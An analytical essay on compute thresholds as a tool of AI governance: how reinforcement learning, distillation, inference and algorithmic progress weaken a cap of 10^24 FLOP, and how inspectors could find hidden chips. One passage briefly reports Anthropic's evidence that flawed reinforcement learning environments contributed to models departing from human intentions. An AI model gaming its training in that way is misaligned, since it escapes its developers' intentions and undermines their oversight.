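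Sacks has a point about small companies, since many start-ups could afford the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. But lawmakers can address his concern without changing the compute threshold. California already does so with its revenue test, and a federal law could copy it.

His claim that 10^25 is far below the frontier is harder to judge. Some company may well have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, but if McCandlish is right, some of the strongest models of 2026 used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and those that took "far less" than 10^26 may have been close to it. A threshold of 10^26 would miss these models, while one of 10^25 would also cover GPT-4. Any threshold Congress chose would either miss some of the best models or include some that are years out of date.

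### Reinforcement learning

The models that scored well without larger pre-training runs got much of their ability from reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a problem, such as a programming task with automatic tests, and lets it try many times. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the approaches that worked more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was an early example of these reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

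Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that pre-training loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He illustrates this with OpenAI's models, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's combined capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137, while o3 scores 149.

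Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI to limit models by their loss. But Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives o1 a nearly identical score of 142.67. Loss also measures ability more closely than FLOP does, because it reflects better data and methods as well as more computation. If two models with the same loss can differ this much, pre-training FLOP will not distinguish them either.

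Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The gap probably overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because leading companies have moved their best researchers and data to reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, before o1 was released, and says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The size of the acceleration also depends on how an index converts test scores into points.

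Pre-training still matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing that almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, but that its pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

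Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a regulator could add it to the total. For a model with 100 billion parameters, producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on one token takes about six. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens then takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer gives the model a million problems, with 100 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total stays below the threshold. With 500 attempts per problem, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's duties would apply.

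The share of training compute used after pre-training has grown well beyond 14%, the highest Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pre-training. By that account, a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the model's training compute.

Kaplan warns that limiting pre-training alone would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

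### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without anyone repeating the teacher's training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with smaller public models, which it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. One student, based on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 50% for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that Alibaba had built itself.

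If each example had 5,000 tokens, fine-tuning the student for one pass through the data took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^22 at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train the underlying Qwen model, assuming the 18 trillion tokens that it reports for that series. The student would exceed the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP if pre-training counted, but would not need approval if only the fine-tuning did.

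Distillation requires an already trained, strong teacher model, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. A strict cap on training compute would eventually leave no new teachers to copy, but until then it would do little to stop people from spreading the abilities of existing models.

### Inference

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or run as many copies working on parts of the same task. Mint's *Explained* reports OpenAI's caveat that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing a model's perplexity.

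Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, for some techniques, using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer can make up for using about 10 times less compute in training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most that the draft treaty allows, could perform like one trained with 10^25 if it used that much more compute per answer. This works best for tasks where the model can check its answers with little compute, as in mathematics and programming.

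Extra inference compute adds to the cost of every use, so it is a poor substitute for training compute when a company serves millions of people. But a laboratory that needs the answer to one hard question can easily afford it.

### Rules for the count

The wider count that most lawmakers chose closes some of these gaps. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on calculating training compute for the EU AI Act keep the wider count and allow a provider to estimate the total if the estimate is accurate to within about 30%.

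Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes the legal provider of the new version if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25. DeepSeek's distillation took well under a thousandth of the compute used to train the Qwen model, so such a modification can greatly improve a model without coming near the threshold.

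California's count also includes later stages of training, so if Anthropic's figures covered only pre-training, some Claude models could still exceed the state's threshold.

Neither set of rules counts the inference that users pay for after release. Both also leave out the largest part of distillation, which is the computation used to train the teacher model. Under the EU rules, a provider would have to count the computation a teacher uses to write training data for its student, but the EU's definition does not mention the teacher's own training. In the DeepSeek example, writing the data probably took less than 10^21 FLOP, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

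Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, as well as pre-training, would track capability more closely but be harder for inspectors to verify. A pre-training run keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. Much of reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation consists of a model writing text, which looks the same on a chip as serving customers. It can also take place in small batches at different sites. Companies that report honestly can add up these operations from their records, but a government that suspected another of cheating would struggle to reconstruct the total.

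### Hooker's critique and the case for a rough filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made many of these points before reasoning models existed. Her July 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* appeared soon after the EU and the Biden administration adopted their thresholds. She concluded that the thresholds, as implemented, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers were overestimating anyone's ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale.

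Hooker argued that newer small models often beat older large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many. The difference in training compute is smaller than the difference in size because Meta used more data. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for 3.5 trillion, so the weaker model still used about five times as much computation. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as models change and combining them with other measures of risk.

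Defenders of thresholds largely accepted the facts but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. A first filter like the one Heim and Koessler wanted can work even if compute correlates imperfectly with capability, because regulators can use other means to add dangerous models that it misses. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

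The case for using training compute as a filter was strong in 2024, when the most capable models were also among the largest. Reasoning models and the reported Claude figures have weakened it, because a filter is useful only if it catches the leading models. Legislators can still repair the filter by lowering the threshold, adding a test of revenue or capability, or designating models individually. Each of these changes makes the rule rely less on training compute alone.

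The studies by Owen, Ruan and Pimpale measure how well compute predicts the ability of a typical model. A treaty cap needs different evidence, because whether it works depends on the most capable model that anyone could build within it. A typical model trained with 10^24 FLOP may be harmless, while one built carefully, with a good teacher model and plenty of inference compute, may be dangerous. Improvements in data, training methods or post-training can raise the capability achievable under the same cap.

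## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken a fixed threshold?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stay fixed, but the best model a developer could train within it would improve. Researchers' central estimates of the rate range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a cap becomes a hundred times weaker in about four years, and at the high end in little more than one. Much of the gap arises because the researchers measured different things, so treaty drafters have to work out which estimate applies to them.

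### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when someone finds a better network design or training procedure or, despite the name, prepares better data. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a developer now needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method gets the same result with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled.

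Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose the reference date is the day a treaty takes effect, and training methods become four times as efficient over the next year. A run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that year has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because a developer would have needed that much to train an equally good model on the day the treaty took effect.

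If efficiency improves by a factor a each year and the cap is T, then after t years the cap allows what once needed

T × a^t

The time until the cap has weakened by a factor R is

t = ln R / ln a

### Estimates from text prediction and from benchmarks

In an early measurement from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. This meant that effective compute had doubled every 16 months (Epoch AI, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*).

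For language models, the usual estimate is that algorithmic progress triples effective compute each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered the losses of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. The paper uses the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and training tokens. It adds a term for the date, so that a parameter or token in 2020 could count for more than one in 2015. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective tokens add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

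One study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a recalculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

Anson Ho, who wrote that article and led the 2024 study, acknowledges the study's weaknesses. It treats efficiency as depending only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill and two colleagues later also estimated that efficiency triples each year, with an interval of 2 to 40 times.

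Loss on old text collections misses most of what post-training does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which GPT-5 is 0.56 points ahead of GPT-4.5, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's series of open models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as many FLOP.

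The range around this figure is 1 to 50. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold gains per year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also tracked the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not those models led in capability, and estimated a ninefold gain per year, with a range of 3 to 40.

Their equation implies that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year under a fixed cap on training compute, more than half the frontier's recent pace of 0.55. At that rate, developers would make a gain as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in about two years. This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements as quickly as before.

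Rougher evidence also suggests efficiency gains of several times a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### Catching up with an existing model

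The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, which contains the 10^24 cap. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the company Artificial Analysis's index, which averaged ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

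The lines cover 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell by half in a year, while the compute needed for a score of 45 fell 30,000-fold. Scher weighted the levels by his own judgement and got an average reduction of 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. The median was 16-fold. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

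The 30,000-fold line shows how one model can distort the result. Grok 3, from xAI, was the first model in the data to score 45, and it used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, though training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16, and the critic withdrew the objection.

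DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of his own treaty's cap. The critic used the same data and predicted 3 × 10^23. Although they had argued at length about the method, their forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. The critic still thought that benchmark scores exaggerate real progress.

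Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute (about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP). The draft treaty would have allowed the newer model but not the older one. Part of the improvement came at inference, where the newer model uses many more tokens because it reasons at length before answering.

### Why the estimates differ

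Scher measured how fast others catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. The main estimates in the two studies by Ho and colleagues are closer to the rate at which better methods advance the frontier. Catching up is easier because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader got there. The leader may also have used far more compute than necessary, as xAI probably did with Grok 3.

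Most importantly, the follower can distil the leader's model or train on text it generates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because part of the compute behind such a model went into its teacher. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones, so an estimate of the compute needed to catch up should include that benefit.

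Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. Benchmark scores, unlike loss, reflect reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some benchmarks. But scores also rise when developers tune their models to the tests or when test questions leak into the training data. Scher counted only pre-training compute for most models and used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so some of the gain he attributes to training comes from extra computation during use.

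Epoch AI's researchers applied a method much like Scher's to their own scale. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress was about tenfold a year, with individual figures from 2 to 400 times, but they considered it too unreliable for the main text. Anson Ho's personal estimate, which allows for post-training, is also tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

### What would happen to a cap of 10^24 FLOP

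The formula turns each rate into a lifetime for the cap in the draft treaty:

| Efficiency gain per year | After two years, 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took | Time until the cap is 100 times weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 years |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers training at the cap would after two years still have less effective compute than the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 probably took. If it grows sixtyfold each year, they would have passed the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks estimates for today's leading models.

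Algorithmic progress is unlikely to continue at the same rate throughout a treaty. At first, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would be catching up with stronger existing models, and the higher rates would apply if the developers could access those models or their outputs. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger models to distil, and the slower rates would apply.

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the best existing models took 10^26. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year until developers under the cap match those models, then threefold a year, after four years the cap would allow training that would take about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency. The figure would be 6.6 × 10^28 at a constant 16-fold rate and 8 × 10^25 at a constant threefold rate. The drafters would therefore need the fast rate to judge when developers under the cap could reproduce today's most capable models,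 and the slow rate to judge when they could build more capable ones.

Extrapolating even the slow rate is risky. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that nine years of progress at their estimated rate would give a 22,000-fold gain, but nothing close to that appears in their data. They saw no compelling evidence that applying every modern technique would let anyone train a very small model to match a very large one. Some gains also happen only once, so a developer who has already adopted reasoning training cannot get the same tenfold improvement from it again.

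Compute estimates mostly cover pre-training, which mattered little while post-training used little compute. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied. When developers put as much compute into reinforcement learning as xAI did with Grok 4, counting only pre-training makes their methods look twice as efficient as they are. If a treaty counted every stage of training, as most lawmakers do, algorithmic progress would weaken its threshold more slowly than these figures imply.

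### Gains that depend on scale

Defenders of a fixed cap can argue that it would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. In the past, methods improved while training runs grew, and the gains from better methods may have been so large only because the runs were growing.

The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced modern components with older ones to see how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined gain from all the changes was only about a third of the product of their individual gains.

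A further experiment compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run because its loss falls faster as compute increases.

If these curves are extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a notable model in 2023, replacing LSTMs with early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in larger runs, multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else Gundlach and colleagues included multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes that matter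 more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

With compute fixed, a developer who already uses transformers and the right balance of data would gain nothing more from them. The remaining improvements amount to a factor of 2.6 over roughly six years, or about 1.2 a year. At that rate, a cap would take almost thirty years to weaken a hundredfold.

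That figure is far too reassuring. It leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates of these gains too uncertain to include. It also leaves out reasoning and reinforcement learning, because their study stops in 2023. Their experiments were tiny, and they extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained.

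Algorithmic gains that depend on scale would weaken a cap of 10^20 FLOP much less than the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's cap is nearly eighty times the largest scale in their reconstruction. At that level, a new design that worked better the more compute it had would already deliver enormous gains, much as the transformer did well below it.

Better data may also explain much of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, though they came out almost six years apart. Efficiency gains of ten times a year would imply a millionfold improvement over that period. He thinks data accounts for a large part of the gain, and notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. Companies improve data by filtering it, paying experts to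 write it and having models generate it, none of which requires a training run above the cap.

### The cost of inventing a better method

Researchers also need compute to find algorithmic improvements. Sastry and colleagues note that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Other ideas work only in large models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have done little for a model the size of GPT-2, so someone who could train only small models might have given up on it.

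*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, counting the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a whole model to check them.

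About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations would still have been possible if each team had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. The draft treaty is looser on both counts, since it would permit unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s and, with approval, runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty, and his finding supports the treaty's choice to restrict some AI research as well as compute.

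Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones, and later work to confirm that a method still works at larger scale. They also leave out whatever the leading companies invented and kept secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used to develop each one grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical one would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

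But a cap on single training runs would not limit total compute. A project that used 10^24 FLOP could be divided into ten runs of 10^23, and a company with a large cluster could run many such projects a year. Tests above the cap would no longer matter much either, because a developer who may not train a model with 10^26 FLOP does not need to know whether a method works at that scale. The requirement for inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP would slow such a developer, however, if approval took long enough.

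Scarcity would also change what researchers work on. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for methods suited to small compute budgets. For years, the companies with the most chips had good reason to favour methods that worked well in very large runs. A treaty would push their researchers to get as much as possible out of 10^24 FLOP.

A cap on training compute would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because developers could no longer get more out of known methods by using ever larger runs. Nobody has observed researchers working under such a limit, but Barnett's data give little reason to expect progress to stop.

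### AI systems that do the research

All the historical rates come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems took over the research, they could improve the methods that produce AI systems, and the gains might compound. Economists and forecasters measure the returns to research with a number, r, which is 1 if doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

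Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their output rises in proportion to efficiency. If r is 2, the first doubling of total research makes them four times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long, and progress speeds up without any extra chips. If r is 0.5, the first doubling makes them only 1.4 times as productive, so the next takes 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

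Epoch AI's article gives reasons to revise those estimates of r both up and down. Many of them assume that efficiency has improved only threefold a year, and a higher rate would raise r. But some of the gains attributed to research effort may have come from larger training runs, which would lower r. Anson Ho came to think a runaway acceleration was less likely, but he still gave about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. In that case, after one year a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow training that had previously taken 10^29 FLOP.

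A training compute cap limits the size of each experiment in automated AI research, but it does not count the inference used to run AI systems as researchers. *The Closing Window* warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. The paper suggests enforcing limits on research by interviewing scientists and tracking where they work, but these methods would then be far less effective. If a treaty took effect after such models existed, its cap could weaken faster than any of the measured rates, unless experiments proved to be the bottleneck.

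## Can the threshold be lowered and still be enforced?

The obvious response to a weakening cap is to lower it. If training methods become a times more efficient each year, a cap that starts at T must fall to

T / a^t

after t years to keep allowing the same capability. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years if efficiency tripled annually, and to about 4 × 10^21 if it rose sixteenfold. Changing the number is easy enough. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could do it immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Enforcing the lower number is much harder, because a smaller training run needs fewer chips, and inspectors are more likely to miss a small group of chips than a large one.

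### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well the threshold can be enforced as it is lowered. They start from the principle that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement, and divide the work into three tasks.

One task of enforcement is to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work. Lowering the threshold does not make this fundamentally harder, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but it does cost more, because more organisations own enough chips to exceed a lower threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards and ordinary processors, which matter more as the threshold falls.

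A treaty body could also track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement. This too should keep working under a lower cap, although losing a few chips in transit would matter more. At a very low cap, simpler chips might be enough for a violation, and someone might manage to build a secret factory to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would still find such a factory more easily than a hidden group of chips.

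The remaining task is to find existing chips that nobody has declared. If the treaty body tracks all new chips, this search has to succeed only once, when the agreement takes effect. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first of the three tasks to fail. Inspectors have to find these chips, whereas for the other two tasks they already know which chips to watch. As the cap falls, the sites that hold undeclared chips also become smaller and harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

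### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, detection becomes much less reliable. Satellites, the main tool, can detect large sites because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size.

The figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s.

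Electricity records are less useful for finding small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Searching for sites down to 0.1 megawatts would mean checking 8 to 90 times as many data centres. In the United States alone, millions of other businesses use about as much power as these small sites.

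Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis. That analysis shows that people can find sites of that size, but it doesn't show that smaller ones would go undetected. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine several methods and use information that isn't public. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, open-source researchers are limited by what satellite images show and by local laws, which differ on which construction records are public.

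The limit is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also do not consider legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, give similar figures based on their own judgement. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

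### From the cap to the size of the search

At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^19 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in nearly four months. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they take about three days and more than nine months. A hidden site just below the detection limit could therefore break a cap of 10^24 before anyone had time to look for it.

The same arithmetic shows how many chips a violator would need at different caps:

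| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 116,000 | 32,000 |
| 10^26 | 11,600 | 3,200 |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 320 |
| 10^24 | 116 | 32 |
| 10^23 | 12 | 3 |

These figures assume full speed, so a real run would need about two and a half times as many chips. Satellites could help enforce a cap of 10^27, and perhaps one of 10^26 if the violator were rushing, but they would be almost useless at 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten found four draft agreements that name a cap. One sets it at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the drafts that are easiest to enforce also allow the most powerful models.

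Enforcing a low cap depends on tracking chips rather than spotting buildings. In the MIRI plan, owners declare their clusters, and the authorities compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to remain of some use for finding clusters as small as 16 H100s, while satellites stop helping somewhere below 1,000. Baker and colleagues would also question the companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides AI chips.

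The plan gives the authorities one day to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100 and two years for the rest. Each deadline is about the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the cap fell to 10^23, the deadlines would have to be ten times shorter, giving the authorities about ten weeks instead of two years to register clusters of 16 H100s.

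Sales records are little help in tracking chips that smugglers have already moved. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Fewer than 120 H100s, running together at full speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days. The MIRI plan would rely on whistleblowers and black-market monitoring to find smuggled chips. Nobody has tested whether these methods could account for enough of the chips.

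### Barnett's closing window

MIRI researcher Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that lowering the threshold will eventually stop working. He says a training threshold is effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model, until a small, unmonitored cluster is enough. If a single consumer graphics card became enough, Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would be infeasible.

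Scher and colleagues calculate that their limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, would have to shrink as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would fall below a single H100 within three years. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary home computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

Barnett's extreme case is still some way off. One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with that much compute, if it takes 10^26 FLOP today, would require methods about 3,000 times as efficient. That would take about seven years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or three years if it improved sixteenfold. The trend may not last that long, and Barnett does not predict a date.

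He worries more about whether governments could recover once the threshold had failed. He thinks hidden or scattered chips would be difficult to bring back under control, but algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method that people already know. He also does not expect a clear warning before the point of no return. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, keep the supply chain concentrated and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. These steps would preserve the option of a cap without limiting AI capabilities in the meantime. Advances in distributed training would also strain thresholds.

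### Restricting research

Since governments cannot keep lowering the cap forever, Barnett and his MIRI colleagues want to slow the progress that makes lowering it necessary. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues include a ban in their draft but concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

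They give three reasons for the ban. First, steady algorithmic improvements would require lowering the cap year after year. Second, progress can come in sudden jumps, which would leave little time to react. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Third, researchers might find a way to build AI that does not rely on deep learning and needs far less compute.

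*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that *compute-independent* improvements, which help even small models, would continue under the strictest hardware controls. It cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier although its developer had limited access to hardware.

The MIRI draft would ban research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute needed to train it. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods that would undermine the treaty's monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering new materials, would remain legal. An international office would decide which sensitive projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Developers who needed approval for a training run could use only techniques on an official whitelist.

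It would be difficult to decide which research belongs in which category, because a better method for training a medical model may also improve a chatbot. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that researchers register sensitive projects in advance, but admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

### Checking that the research has stopped

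Scher lists 28 methods that could help governments verify a research ban, but none could reliably detect a small experiment. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

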